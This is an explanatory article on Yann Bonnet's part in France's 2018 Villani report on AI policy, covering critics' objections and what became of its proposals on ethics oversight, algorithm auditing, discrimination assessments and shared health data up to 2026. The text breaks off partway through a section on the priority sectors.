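# Yann Bonnet's public defence of the Villani report's proposals on AI ethics, transparency and data

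## Yann Bonnet's role in the Villani report

Yann Bonnet was one of six named members of the mission who worked with Cédric Villani on the Villani report, a set of recommendations on artificial intelligence policy for France and Europe. Bonnet, an engineer, at the time ran the staff of the French Digital Council (Conseil national du numérique, or CNNum), the independent commission that advises the French government on digital policy. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe had commissioned the report from Villani, a member of parliament and a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2010. It appeared in March 2018 as "Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle" ("For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence"). Most of it concerns data, research, jobs and ecology, but one of its six parts deals with ethics, including how outsiders might examine an algorithm and how developers might catch discrimination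 before release.

### Machine learning, black boxes and the GDPR

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows. In older software, a person writes the steps, such as refusing a loan if income is below a certain level. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies examples, called training data, such as several thousand past loan files with the bank's decision on each. A training procedure then adjusts the system's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. Good data therefore gives its holder an advantage that code alone does not. But a system can also repeat old habits recorded in its data. If the bank's staff used to turn down people from certain districts, a system trained on their decisions will probably do the same, even though nobody wrote a rule about districts.

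A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose way of turning one into the other they cannot readily understand. Sometimes this is because a company keeps its code secret, though an inspector with legal powers could examine it. In other cases people can read the code but learn little from it, because each result depends on a great many parameters at once and no single one means much. Testers can work around both problems from outside the system by submitting matched cases and comparing the results. This can show that two groups are treated differently, but it is much less useful for finding out why.

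European law already addressed some of these issues. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began to apply it in May 2018, two months after the Villani report came out. The regulation governs personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. It lets people see the data an organisation holds on them and, in many cases, take it to another service. It also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, and requires organisations to give meaningful information about the logic involved. These are mostly individual rights, but discrimination often shows only across a group. A person refused a loan cannot tell from that refusal how the bank treats everyone else in the district.

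### The Council and the Digital Republic law

A presidential decree created the Council in April 2011. In *Transformation numérique*, the slides and speaking notes for a talk, Bonnet (2017) described it as having thirty unpaid members, half of them women, from research, business, investment and activism. Its members liked to call it a lobby for people who have none, meaning citizens, start-ups and small firms without the time or money to press their case on the authorities. According to CNNum's *Rapport d’activité du Conseil national du numérique 2017* (2018), the secretariat had eleven people and the year's budget was 86,953 euros. The members debated and voted on opinions, usually at a monthly meeting. The secretariat did the background research, arranged the hearings and helped with the drafting.

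Bonnet joined as general rapporteur in 2013 and became secretary general in 2015, according to the biography in AI for Humanity's *For a Meaningful AI*, the English edition of the Villani report. In between, he steered a national consultation on digital policy that the prime minister had launched in 2014. It drew 17,678 contributions from about 5,000 participants, online and at public events. The government then put its draft bill online so that anyone could comment on or amend each article, which Bonnet called a first for a French law. By his count, this produced more than ninety changes and five new articles. He also acknowledged that the participants were disproportionately male, urban and from the higher professions, and that some of the most popular proposals never reached the statute, including a duty on public administrations to use open-source software.

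The result was the Digital Republic law of 7 October 2016. It requires a public body that bases a decision about an individual on an algorithm to say so in the decision. If the person asks, the body must also supply the algorithm's rules and the main features of how it applied them. Under a decree of March 2017, the answer must state how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, the parameters and their weighting, and the operations performed. All but the smallest bodies must also publish the rules of the main algorithms they use for such decisions.

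This obligation applied only to public bodies and to decisions about individuals, with exceptions for legally protected secrets. It suits software whose rules were written by people. A system that has learned from examples may have no rules to disclose, only parameters, which are of little use to a citizen. For private platforms, the law instead imposed a duty of *loyauté*, roughly fair dealing, which the Council had championed.

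### What Bonnet and the Council said about algorithms in 2017

Bonnet gave the talk on 23 March 2017 to ANAJ-IHEDN, an association of young alumni of France's institute for higher defence studies. That audience may be why he built it around sovereignty. He divided sovereignty into four capacities: the state's ability to raise taxes, companies' ability to produce and keep economic value, the public authorities' ability to regulate, and people's ability to defend their fundamental rights. He placed artificial intelligence under the second and the inspection of algorithms under the third.

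Bonnet argued that recent advances in AI came from large amounts of data, computing power and sophisticated algorithms. Researchers developed the algorithms largely in the open, so anyone could obtain them, but data and computing power remained scarce, and the big platforms were well placed for data. He therefore saw a risk that French and European companies would become mere customers for software built elsewhere. In the car industry, for example, he expected software to rise from 40% to perhaps 70% of a vehicle's added value within ten years. He told his audience that the value lay far more in the training data than in the algorithm. He said companies and public bodies should work out which of their data could be useful and think about pooling it, on terms that left them control over its use or gave them a fair return.

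Bonnet's argument has two weaknesses. It depends on the algorithms staying open, and his evidence for that was the practice of the time, such as Google's release of its TensorFlow software. He also named computing power as a bottleneck but left it out of his conclusion, although pooled data is of limited use to a company that cannot afford to train on it.

On platforms he started from a complaint by businesses that depended on them. They reported sudden removal from listings, discriminatory pricing and unannounced changes to the technical interfaces their own software relied on. They struggled to document any of it objectively, Bonnet said, because the algorithms were completely opaque to them. Fair dealing, as he defined it, meant that a platform should say what it does, do what it says, and give others the means to check. The last part is the demanding one, and most of the proposals he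 presented served it:

- a corps of algorithm experts whom the authorities could call on, with a new course of study combining law and data science to train them;
- experiments to develop a proper method for inspecting algorithms;
- reverse engineering, which means working out how a system behaves from the outside, to detect discrimination;
- a European agency, supported by an open network of contributors, that would publish ratings of how fairly platforms behave.

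The talk is good evidence of what Bonnet was willing to argue in public, but weak evidence that he originated the proposals. The notes repeatedly present proposals as the Council's. The Council had proposed the rating agency three years earlier, in a 2014 report, according to CNNum's *Une proposition de régulation souple et collaborative* (2015). The passages on AI link to the Council's work on the subject, and two days before the talk the Council and France Stratégie, a government policy institute, had delivered a study of AI's economic and social effects. Bonnet did put his name to the agency idea in September 2017, in an article for the journal *I2D* written with Judith Herzog, a rapporteur at the Council. Its title translates as "For a European agency for digital trust".

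After about a hundred expert hearings in France, elsewhere in Europe and the United States, the Council took the same questions to the public in a consultation on platforms that ran from 10 October to 26 November 2017. The programme for the launch, CNNum's *Consultation publique sur la confiance dans la société numérique*, lists three challenges, the first of which was to open the black boxes and get better at detecting discriminatory effects in platforms' algorithms. Bonnet had ten minutes to present the consultation as a whole. Rand Hindi, a Council member who ran an AI company, led the session on discrimination and black boxes with guests from AlgoTransparency, a project that tracks what recommendation algorithms promote, so what was said there should not be attributed to Bonnet.

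On 20 November, the Council held a workshop with the computer science institute Inria. One group discussed how to audit platforms from outside, which is difficult because a platform shows each user something different, so an outsider sees only a small part of what the system does. According to CNNum, participants proposed secure tools that would let people automatically share their search results, browsing histories and online profiles, so that associations, researchers and regulators could study them together. The other group discussed how to build algorithms that are transparent from the start, and the difficulty of agreeing on a standard of responsibility for them.

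In December the government appointed thirty new members to the Council, led by the investor Marie Ekeland. Within days a dispute broke out over a request to remove one of them, the journalist Rokhaya Diallo, and the members resigned collectively on 19 December. Bonnet remained secretary general, and the secretariat continued its other large task, the Villani mission.

### The Villani mission

The mission lasted six months, from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues (2018) name its members and their jobs:

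| Member | Post at the time |
|---|---|
| Cédric Villani | Mathematician and member of parliament for Essonne |
| Marc Schoenauer | Research director at Inria |
| Yann Bonnet | Secretary general of the Council |
| Charly Berthet | Head of legal and institutional affairs at the Council |
| Anne-Charlotte Cornut | Rapporteur at the Council |
| François Levin | Head of economic and social affairs at the Council |
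| Bertrand Rondepierre | Armaments engineer at the defence procurement agency |

Villani's foreword mentions seven full-time people, which matches the list only if he is one of them. Four of the other six came from the Council, as did at least seven of the ten people thanked for their support, judging by the staff list in the Council's activity report. The mission was therefore largely the Council's secretariat, joined by an AI researcher and a defence engineer and led by Villani, a mathematician. It is unsurprising, then, that the ethics part of the report opens with a section on opening the black box, a phrase the Council had used in its consultation a few months before, though the staffing does not show which of the four introduced it.

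Villani and colleagues acknowledge an earlier government exercise called France IA, a report by parliament's office for scientific and technological assessment, and work on the ethics of algorithms by the data protection authority, the CNIL. They also credit contributions from hundreds of experts and thousands of citizens. In December the association Parlement & Citoyens opened an online consultation for them. The team made short visits to ten places abroad, including Palo Alto, Beijing and Haifa, and two science-fiction writers let it include some of their stories. This was wide consultation for six months' work, but it makes individual authorship hard to trace because the report condenses so much of other people's material.

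President Emmanuel Macron presented the national AI strategy that drew on the report at the Collège de France in Paris on 29 March 2018.

The evidence supports describing Bonnet as a member of the mission. The report's list of members and the biography in its English edition both give his post at the Council but no separate title within the mission. The biography's words "General Rapporteur" refer to his first job at the Council, though they could easily be misread as his role in the Villani report. Later descriptions are less precise. CYBERSEC Forum's *Yann Bonnet*, a conference biography, describes him as accompanying Villani in the mission, and The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* describes him as contributing to the report. Neither credits him with a particular chapter.

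### Bonnet's later posts

Bonnet left the Council in 2018 for ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency under the prime minister's office, and was its chief of staff until 2021. He also sat on the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed in 2018 to advise it on ethics and policy. CYBERSEC Forum and The Innovator both mention his membership but give no dates for it.

He then became deputy chief executive of Campus Cyber, a site in the La Défense business district outside Paris that brings together companies, state services, researchers and training bodies working on cybersecurity. It opened in February 2022, according to Campus Cyber's *Directeur/Directrice général(e) (H/F)* (2025), an advertisement for its top job. It is unclear whether Bonnet still works there. Campus Cyber (2025) announced on 29 September 2025 that Farida Poulain would become director general,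 and the announcement does not mention him or the post of deputy.

### Whose views are whose

The Villani report was written jointly, so it is evidence of what the team proposed. As a listed member, Bonnet shares general responsibility for it, but his membership does not show that he wrote any particular recommendation or would, given the choice, have defended it in those terms. Evidence of what he himself argued has to come from a text he signed or a record of his remarks. The March 2017 notes provide such a record, although he was often speaking for the Council. The programme for the October launch shows only that he was due to speak for ten minutes.

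## What Bonnet said in public and how critics were answered

Web searches in French and English found no interview, talk or signed article in which Bonnet explained the Villani report after its release in March 2018. The searches did not cover news archives, event recordings or the Council's activity report for 2018, so such a statement may exist. The defence on record comes from Villani, the mission's leader, who answered questions at two parliamentary hearings and in writing. His answers touch on every main part of the report, but Bonnet might have argued differently.

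### Bonnet on pooling threat information

In his one recorded interview from these years, Bonnet discussed Campus Cyber with The Innovator, an English-language publication on digital business. The interview is undated, but he cites a 2022 risk report and the site had recently opened. He argued that the researchers, start-ups, large companies and public bodies working on cybersecurity in France and Europe were too scattered to stand up to attackers. He wanted them to create "the equivalent of a Creative Commons for cybersecurity", a reference to the standard licences that authors use to let others reuse their work. This included a working group of 108 companies that would pool what they knew about attacks to trace the criminals.

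He also said that "no one actor can dominate," explaining that the French state held 44% of the company behind the site and private shareholders 56%. Board members had to be European, though companies from elsewhere could join.

All this concerns security, and Bonnet did not connect it with the report, though it resembles his 2017 advice that organisations pool data on terms that leave them in control. But threat information is easier to share than most data, because two banks attacked by the same gang both gain from exchanging it and neither reveals much. A bank that contributes its loan files to a shared training set may be helping a competitor. The interview is therefore weak support for pooling the data that AI companies compete over.

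### The mission's methods

The criticism that comes closest to Bonnet is about how the mission worked. Olivier Ezratty, a consultant who writes about the technology industry, made it in *Ce que révèle le Rapport Villani*, published on Opinions Libres on 30 March 2018, the day after Macron's speech. By his account, the mission heard 420 people in groups of five to twenty, giving each person five to ten minutes. Researchers defended research and lawyers wanted to change the law, and he thought the result averaged out their requests. He added that the five Council staff he counted on the team had little else to do once the Council's members had resigned. Villani and colleagues list four.

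Villani presented the report to parliament a week later, on 5 April. In the minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Présentation, ouverte à la presse, par M. Cédric Villani* (2018), he says the team came from engineering, research (some of it applied in industry), law and social science, and calls this mix fundamental. His description answers any suggestion that the team's range of disciplines was narrow, but every post on the mission's list was in parliament or a public body, which may help to explain the gap that bothered Ezratty most.

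### Industry, ethics and the GDPR

Ezratty welcomed the report's ethical ambitions but thought its industrial policy very thin. By his count, 113 of its 135 proposals dealt with the use of AI and the market for it in France. He argued that a digital company can hardly become a world leader without a large, uniform market to grow in, and that France is too small and Europe too fragmented to provide one. He noted that, on transport, the report did not name French companies such as Valeo or Navya and never mentioned 5G. On hardware, it explained new kinds of processor clearly but proposed only a supercomputer, which would probably run on American chips.

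On the question of scale, Mission Villani's official summary, *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018), says that Europe does not necessarily need a "European Google" and should invent its own model. Villani went further in April, when the deputy Marie-Noëlle Battistel asked why software had received less attention than data. He replied that researchers around the world share their algorithms, so most of the value comes from data and the chance to experiment. He recalled a medical study whose results depended far more on the quality of the database than on the algorithm.

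Bonnet had made much the same case in 2017. That case explains why a government might start with data, but Ezratty's complaint was about the long process of turning data into a product that sells abroad, and the study has no bearing on that. Villani went further than Bonnet on computing power. He put the gap in hardware investment between the United States and all of Europe at tens of billions of dollars, and said Europe would have to close at least part of it.

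Battistel also asked what the proposals would cost. Villani said the team had done many calculations but deliberately left them out of the report, because the budgets for research, transport, defence and the rest differed so much in size. That is a good reason not to publish a total, but a poor one for giving no figure for any single proposal.

Villani answered in writing the remaining questions that members of the public had submitted online. One compared France's €1.5 billion of public money with China's €19 billion. In *Réponse de Cédric Villani, premier vice-président de l’OPECST, à 26 questions d’internautes*, Villani (2018) replied that only Europe as a whole could be compared with China, and that France could do nothing without Europe. But in another answer he said that connecting Europe's databases across so many languages, business models and administrations was an extraordinary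 challenge, which conceded much of Ezratty's point about fragmentation.

Critics also charged that Europe would regulate what others built. At the conference where Villani launched the report, Antoine Petit, head of the national research centre CNRS, warned against becoming specialists in ethics while the Chinese and Americans became specialists in business. Ezratty reports that the audience applauded heartily. In early April, European Scientist's editorial *Europe trapped in the artificial intelligence paradox* repeated the warning and asked how Europe could join a race that runs on huge databases while bringing in the GDPR. It also quoted the economist Philippe Silberzahn, who thought people could work out the ethics of AI only by building it, and that the report condemned France to watch from the sidelines.

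When someone put Petit's choice to him, Villani wrote that France needed both ethics and business, and that all the big companies were taking up ethics anyway. This is a weak answer, because ethics no longer sets Europe apart if American companies adopt it too.

Villani made a better argument about the GDPR at the April hearing, which was that it protects the trust people need before they will share their data. He said one person's medical file is of little use by itself but becomes valuable alongside thousands of others. People had so far been very willing to share health data, but he expected that to change if they lost trust in the system. He compared the regulation to a safety net that allows people to do acrobatics.

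For health data, at least, this is a reasonable reply to the claim that protection and AI conflict. It does not help a European company find customers. Villani also acknowledged that protection had drawbacks. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Cédric Villani* (2018) records a second hearing, on 7 November, before deputies preparing to revise the bioethics law. He told them that permission for a research project sometimes took several years, long enough to put a start-up out of business. He preferred the GDPR's general approach, which is to trust organisations at the outset, check them afterwards and fine them heavily for breaches.

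### Shared data and the priority sectors

The report wanted the state to encourage companies and public bodies to share data. Ezratty doubted that this would give French companies an advantage, because the more open data is, the less it distinguishes one competitor from another, and because data about French users mostly helps companies that sell in France. Villani answered in April that access could be graded between full publication and complete secrecy, and that European or public bodies might see more than others. But he said it would be criminal to stop a foreign company from developing a revolutionary application where a need was vital. Graded access could therefore preserve some advantage, though perhaps least in health, where vital needs are common and where he saw a major use for France's large databases.

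In November Villani described data as a common good. On this view, neither the patient nor the hospital owns a medical record, and using it requires permission from both. He thought people underestimated governance, meaning who decides on access and who answers for it. The Paris public hospitals had reported that settling these questions took at least as long as the technical work. He said that once people realise data is precious, their natural reflex is to withhold it, even from another department of the same company.

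He chose health, transport, the environment and defence as priority sectors for the same reason, because he expected no sharing there unless the state encouraged it. Some critics misreported the list. Ezratty, for example, gave five sectors, including education and agriculture, which the report covers in supplementary chapters. Villani had advised against betting heavily on education because there was little evidence about which tools worked. He pointed to an American scheme for rating teachers by algorithm, whose unstable results had led schools to dismiss good teachers.

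Ezratty's main objection holds despite his miscount. He wanted to know where France had a chance of being better than its competitors, and Villani instead explained why the state should step in.

### Auditing systems that nobody fully understands

Ezratty thought the report put too much emphasis on explainability, the degree to which people can learn why a system produced a result in terms they understand. He wrote that nobody explains the decisions of ordinary software either, for example when a bank card stops working on a trip abroad.

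Villani partly agreed. He said in November that patients and experts adopt a technology mainly because it works, just as people drive cars they do not understand because others they trust have tested them. He wanted more research on explainability but would not make it a condition of use. He added that responsibility becomes more fragile when nobody can explain a system's result. That seems a sufficient reply to the bank card example, since a doctor who acts on a wrong diagnosis bears more responsibility.

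A harder objection comes from philosophy. Pégny and Ibnouhsein (2018), in *Quelle transparence pour les algorithmes d’apprentissage machine ?*, distinguish four things that people mean by a transparent algorithm:

- **Loyalty:** the functions that the provider declares match those it knows the system performs.
- **Fairness:** the results do not discriminate against a category of people.
- **Explainability:** users of any educational background can get a clear view of what the system does and how.
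- **Intelligibility:** the designer can understand how the system works and check that it has the desired properties.

They argue that intelligibility comes first, because one must understand an algorithm to explain or audit it. A provider who does not understand a system cannot vouch for its fairness, and at the time nobody could guarantee such understanding for many machine-learning systems. Their argument is about machine learning in general, but it is relevant to the report's recommendation that sworn inspectors examine algorithms, and to Bonnet's 2017 demand that platforms let others check them.

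Villani's statements contain two possible replies. One is that researchers can work out the reasons for a decision afterwards by looking for the few factors that influenced it most. He compared this to a psychoanalyst helping a patient understand an act the patient could not explain. The other is that experts could test a system by examining how developers had built the database, verifying the vital parts of the code and feeding in false data to see how the system behaved. He did not think they could formally verify all of a large, constantly changing industrial program. In his written answers, he called source-code transparency a lure when the code is too large or complex to understand, and said the ability to test it mattered more.

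In one of his examples, developers train a system to tell malignant tumours from benign ones. Some of the malignant images come from a ward that treats the worst cases, while the benign images come from many places. The system may learn to recognise where an image came from instead of whether the tumour is malignant. An inspector can spot this danger by asking about the source of the images or testing the system with matched cases, without understanding any of its parameters.

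So an audit can find faults in a system that nobody fully understands. Pégny and Ibnouhsein have a stronger argument if the aim is a guarantee, because tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to try. They also warn that providers may offer plausible but false explanations. Villani's comparison rather supports this warning, since a patient can come away from analysis with a coherent story that is wrong.

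They do distinguish between understanding a whole procedure and understanding one of its results, which narrows the problem. Someone refused a benefit only needs to be told that it is reserved for couples with more than two children, without an explanation of the administrative law behind it. This is close to what Villani meant by reasons a human can understand. Where a system has no such rule, the best available explanation is an estimate of which factors weighed most in the result.

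### Ethics oversight and discrimination

A short criticism of the report's ethics comes from Manuel Zacklad, of the CNAM in Paris, and Antoinette Rouvroy, of the University of Namur in Belgium. In *L’éthique située de l'IA et ses controverses* (2022), they cite the report in passing, in brackets, as an example of approaches that are "sometimes a little incantatory", and do not go through its proposals.

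Taken literally, the remark is unfair, because the mission had proposed actual institutions. In April Villani described an independent committee modelled on the CCNE, which advises on the ethics of life sciences and health. The government had not yet decided whether to create a separate body or add a chamber to the CCNE. In November Villani still wanted a separate committee eventually, but he would accept a temporary college within the CCNE, which could pass on its experience.

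Zacklad and Rouvroy's wider and more serious objection is to an ethics that takes a technology as given and then tries to soften its effects with legal safeguards, better data and clearer explanations. They think deep learning, which uses many-layered networks of adjustable numbers, is inherently opaque, so these remedies cannot remove that opacity. They conclude that institutions should never let such systems make decisions with a high human impact, and that the people affected should help decide which systems get built.

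Villani's November answers partly address this. His committee would consider whether an algorithm should be used at all, leaving its technical quality to others, and he insisted that a human must always be responsible. But the committee would only give opinions, which falls well short of the role Zacklad and Rouvroy want for the people affected.

Villani once spoke about the dangers of AI for the whole team, which included Bonnet. According to the Assemblée nationale's April minutes, he said they all believed that AI becoming autonomous would not be the danger for a long time to come. He feared deliberate manipulation, such as targeted political messages, and economic practices that widened inequality.

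He also argued that discrimination makes systems less effective, saying that databases will be biased without enough diversity among the people who build AI. This argument is plausible for face recognition, which has performed poorly on women of colour. It fails for one of Zacklad and Rouvroy's examples, a recruitment system trained on records in which men hold most of the senior posts. Such a system may discriminate because it reproduces those records very accurately. Making it fairer could lower its measured accuracy, so somebody has to decide that fairness is worth the loss of accuracy.

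Villani defended the report's target of 40% women in digital courses as ambitious but necessary. He acknowledged that the share of women admitted to study mathematics, his own subject, at the École normale supérieure was no higher than 25 years earlier. Ezratty applauded the aim and expected it to take a generation.

### The neglect of culture

The artist Grégory Chatonsky attacked the report on different grounds in *Une intelligence (artificielle) sans imagination*. He thought it naive to treat companies as reliable partners while ignoring the concentration of capital. He also rejected its reasoning that AI must become green because it consumes a great deal of energy, and that it will then solve the ecological problem in general. His main complaint was that the report judged everything by its usefulness to the economy. He argued that AI draws on fiction, art and images as well as science,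 and that American companies know people want what is desirable more than what is useful. Yet the report left culture aside and offered no public policy for art.

Chatonsky is least convincing on ecology. He names education as a priority sector and omits the environment, which was one of the report's four. Villani did not present AI as a general cure. He told the April hearing that it could waste energy as well as save it, that its infrastructure polluted, and that people should ask whether the largest computations were worth running.

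No reply from Bonnet or Villani to the criticism about culture has come to light. The nearest thing is Villani's explanation of the French title, in which *donner un sens* means to give public policy a direction, to make sense of confusing developments and to explain them to the public. Chatonsky asks where a shared meaning could come from if not from culture, and Villani's explanation does not answer this. The science-fiction stories in the report tend to support Chatonsky's point that the mission noticed the role of imagination but drew no practical conclusion from it.

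## What became of the proposals by 2026

The closest thing to an official progress report is *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a review of French AI policy by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office. The auditors sorted the Villani report's recommendations by how far the government had carried them out, and judged that about a third were still largely to be done in 2025.

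The auditors treated a recommendation as met if the state had done most of what it called for, whatever the state's reasons, so the other two thirds are not necessarily the report's achievements. The auditors do link the report to Macron's strategy of March 2018, which followed its delivery, and to a later funding programme, which used the four priority sectors that the mission had chosen. Most of the other proposals resemble something that now exists, sometimes closely, but there is no record of where the idea came from.

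### The ethics committee

The digital ethics committee that Villani wanted began as a pilot, which the prime minister launched in December 2019, according to CCNEN's *Le Président de la République nomme Claude Kirchner* (2025). Claude Kirchner, a computer scientist from Inria and member of the CCNE, went on to lead it. A decree of May 2024 created the permanent committee, the CCNEN, and in February 2025 Macron made Kirchner its president for three years. At that point, almost seven years after the Villani report came out, the prime minister had yet to name the committee's twenty members.

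The committee can choose its own subjects or take questions from public authorities. It publishes opinions and recommendations, organises public debates, and relies on the CCNE for money and administration. This is close to what Villani described to parliament. But the announcement attributes the pilot to the prime minister and does not mention the report, so the report's influence is plausible but undocumented. The committee is also purely advisory, so it does not resolve Zacklad and Rouvroy's objection.

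The armed forces have had their own ethics committee since January 2020. It gave an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons systems in 2021 and another on military uses of AI in January 2025.

### Inspecting and explaining algorithms

France has come closer to creating the corps of algorithm experts that Bonnet presented in 2017 than the sworn inspectors proposed in the report. PEReN, a government unit created in 2020, analyses how digital platforms work so that regulators can set or adapt their rules. Inria ran a pilot project, RegalIA, to bring in researchers to help. The Cour des comptes describes PEReN as a source of expertise for other authorities and doesn't mention sworn inspectors.

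The government announced INESIA, the national institute for evaluating AI and its security, in January 2025. It is the French counterpart of the AI safety institutes in an international network that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. It has no legal existence of its own, but links PEReN and Inria with the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the national testing laboratory, LNE. The state set aside €36 million for this work, but by 30 June 2025 it had committed none of the money and had not chosen an agency to manage it. Even when fully operational, an institute for evaluating AI models would do little for the platform-dependent businesses whose complaints Bonnet described in 2017.

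Work on testing methods made more progress. In July 2018 the government's innovation council made the security and certification of AI systems one of its "grand challenges". One result, the Confiance.ai programme, put more than a hundred software components online, at various stages of maturity. This fits Villani's preference for testing over access to code. But the auditors found that the challenges lost momentum once their coordinators left, and that nobody had kept full track of the money or the results.

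The Defender of Rights' *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024) covers what individuals learn about decisions that affect them. The Defender is an independent authority that takes complaints about public services. France had banned fully automated individual decisions in public services since 1978, but in 2018, the year of the Villani report, the government changed the law to allow public bodies to make more of them.

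The Defender had doubts about decisions that agencies call only "partially automated", because it is unclear how much humans contribute to them, and an official who approves every result without examining it gives no protection to the people affected. The Defender also questioned the explanations that people receive, noting that even the designers of a learning system may lose the ability to understand its logic. Pégny and Ibnouhsein had raised the same worry in 2018.

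The Defender had received relatively few complaints about any of this, and explained that people object to the outcome of a decision because they cannot see the process behind it. But some complaints pointed to possible systemic problems, especially with Affelnet, an online procedure for allocating school places. This supports the mission's case for outside inspection, since a right to request an explanation mainly helps people who already suspect something. The Defender also saw advantages in automation. For example, an agency that has to write down its criteria for nursery places may end up with a less arbitrary system than before.

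### Discrimination assessments and the AI Act

The Villani report proposed a discrimination impact assessment, in which developers would check before release whether a system treats groups of people unfairly. A similar idea came up in the European High-Level Expert Group on AI, to which Bonnet belonged. Its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, set out seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and non-discrimination. They recommend assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights before development wherever it might endanger those rights. In July 2020 the group published a list of questions that organisations could use to assess their own systems.

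Both documents are voluntary. About fifty members wrote them jointly, so they are not evidence of Bonnet's own views. The preamble to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, refers to the guidelines, which links the eventual law to a group that included a member of the Villani mission, but no available source says the group took the idea from the French report.

Article 27 of the AI Act turned the idea into a legal duty, the fundamental rights impact assessment. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* reproduces its terms, which differ from the discrimination impact assessment in several ways:

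| | Villani report | AI Act, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries it out | The developer | The organisation that uses the system, if it is a public body, provides public services, or uses AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| When | Before release | Before first use |
| What it looks for | Unfair treatment of groups | Risks to any fundamental right |
| Which systems | AI systems generally | Systems on the Act's high-risk list, except those for critical infrastructure |

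The organisation must describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and the specific risks to those people. It must also set out its arrangements for human oversight, what it will do if things go wrong and how people can complain, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment guide*. If it has already covered some of this in a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, the new assessment adds to the old one. The Villani report had used that GDPR procedure as its model.

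Article 27 covers more rights than the French proposal but applies to far fewer organisations. For instance, it normally doesn't apply to a company that uses AI to sort job applications, unless the company provides public services. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer federation CECU criticises this limited scope and the minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for active participation in the assessments.

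For developers, the closer equivalent is another part of the Act, which requires the makers of high-risk systems to look for bias, prevent it and correct it. This often requires sensitive data, which the GDPR tightly restricts. A bank, for example, cannot easily tell whether its system disadvantages people of a particular ethnic origin if it does not know anyone's origin. The Act already let makers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose in exceptional cases. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the makers and users of other AI, under the same safeguards. This may help the mission's original aim more than Article 27 does, although the permission does not itself require anyone to look for bias.

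The Omnibus also postponed the main duties, those for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, they now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the 2027 date for systems on the high-risk list. Article 27 concerns only systems on that list, so its duty should also start on 2 December 2027.

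Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The EU said the change was needed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies to supervise the rules. So in December 2026, more than eight years after the mission proposed its assessment, nobody has to carry out the European version yet.

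### Shared health data

The Health Data Hub is the largest test of the report's proposals on shared data. It is linked fairly directly to the report, since Macron announced it in the March 2018 speech that presented the strategy. Parliament created it by a law of 24 July 2019. On paper, it comes close to a data commons, meaning data that several parties contribute to, use and govern together. It is meant to bring together health data on everyone treated in France and give researchers and companies simpler, secure access. Its 56 member organisations include the state, hospitals, insurers, researchers, industry and patients, and the head of a patients' federation chairs its general assembly.

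France gave Microsoft the contract to host the Hub in 2019 without a competitive tender, PYMNTS reports, citing Reuters. The Hub opened early, in April 2020, because of the pandemic. That October the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, noted that the data could not legally leave the European Union, but that the risk of a request from American intelligence services could not be entirely ruled out. It required special precautions. The government then promised to move the Hub to a European host within two years, but missed the deadline.

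The Cour des comptes describes the consequences. In January 2022 the state stopped seeking permission for the Hub to hold a copy of the main national health database, because it expected the data protection authority to refuse. The health insurance fund had to do much of the Hub's work with no extra resources, and approval and delivery of data for a project could take more than six months. The auditors also criticised the debate for dwelling on where to host the data without weighing the actual risks against the benefits to public health, or comparing the Hub's data with equally sensitive data on other foreign clouds.

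That criticism is partly fair, but it underrates the importance of trust. Villani had argued that data sharing depends on trust, and a government that breaks its promise to move the data makes that trust harder to earn.

On 23 April 2026 the Hub chose a French host, Scaleway, after checking bids against more than 350 technical requirements. According to the Plateforme des données de santé (2026), as the Hub is now called in French, each bidder met only some of them, and some security features had not yet been built. Compare the Cloud's *Scaleway picked as sovereign cloud host for France's Health Data Hub* reports that Scaleway was still working towards SecNumCloud, the French security standard for sensitive public data. The Hub expects to have its own copy of the main database between late 2026 and early 2027.

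Meanwhile, hospitals have built 54 data warehouses of their own, and fewer than half of the 16 that the France 2030 investment plan supports report scientific publications based on their data, according to What's Up Doc's *Données de santé* (2026), which summarises a new review by the Cour des comptes. This is an early measure, because research takes years to publish. Long-term funding is uncertain. Boero's *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux* (2026) reports that public authorities have put €75 million into the warehouses, and that the auditors regret that the warehouses still depend partly on foreign providers. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Plateforme des données de santé* (2026) says the auditors have also accepted that the Hub will no longer be the single point of access to university hospitals' data, which would move France from one national pool towards a network.

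European law has gone further than the Hub in some respects. The Data Governance Act of 2022 set rules for neutral intermediaries that help organisations share data. The Data Act of 2023 lets users of connected products obtain the data their products generate and pass it to another company. A 2025 regulation on a European Health Data Space will open health records to research across borders, and the Hub was preparing for it in May 2026, according to Plateforme des données de santé's *Relevé de décisions* (2026). Like the report's proposals, these laws are based on the belief that data should circulate more, which was common in Brussels well before 2018.

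### The priority sectors and Europe

The "AI Challenges" are the clearest case of direct adoption, but also one of the least successful. About a dozen challenges invited developers to solve problems for ten companies and seven public bodies in the four sectors the mission had named. A ministry evaluation found that the sponsors adopted the resulting technology in only about one case in ten, because nobody had rigorously tested whether it was robust enough for the intended use.

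Other work in the four sectors was larger, though the sums below cover different periods, so they are not strictly comparable. The environment and transport figures come from the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a country note that draws on a 2024 survey and interviews.

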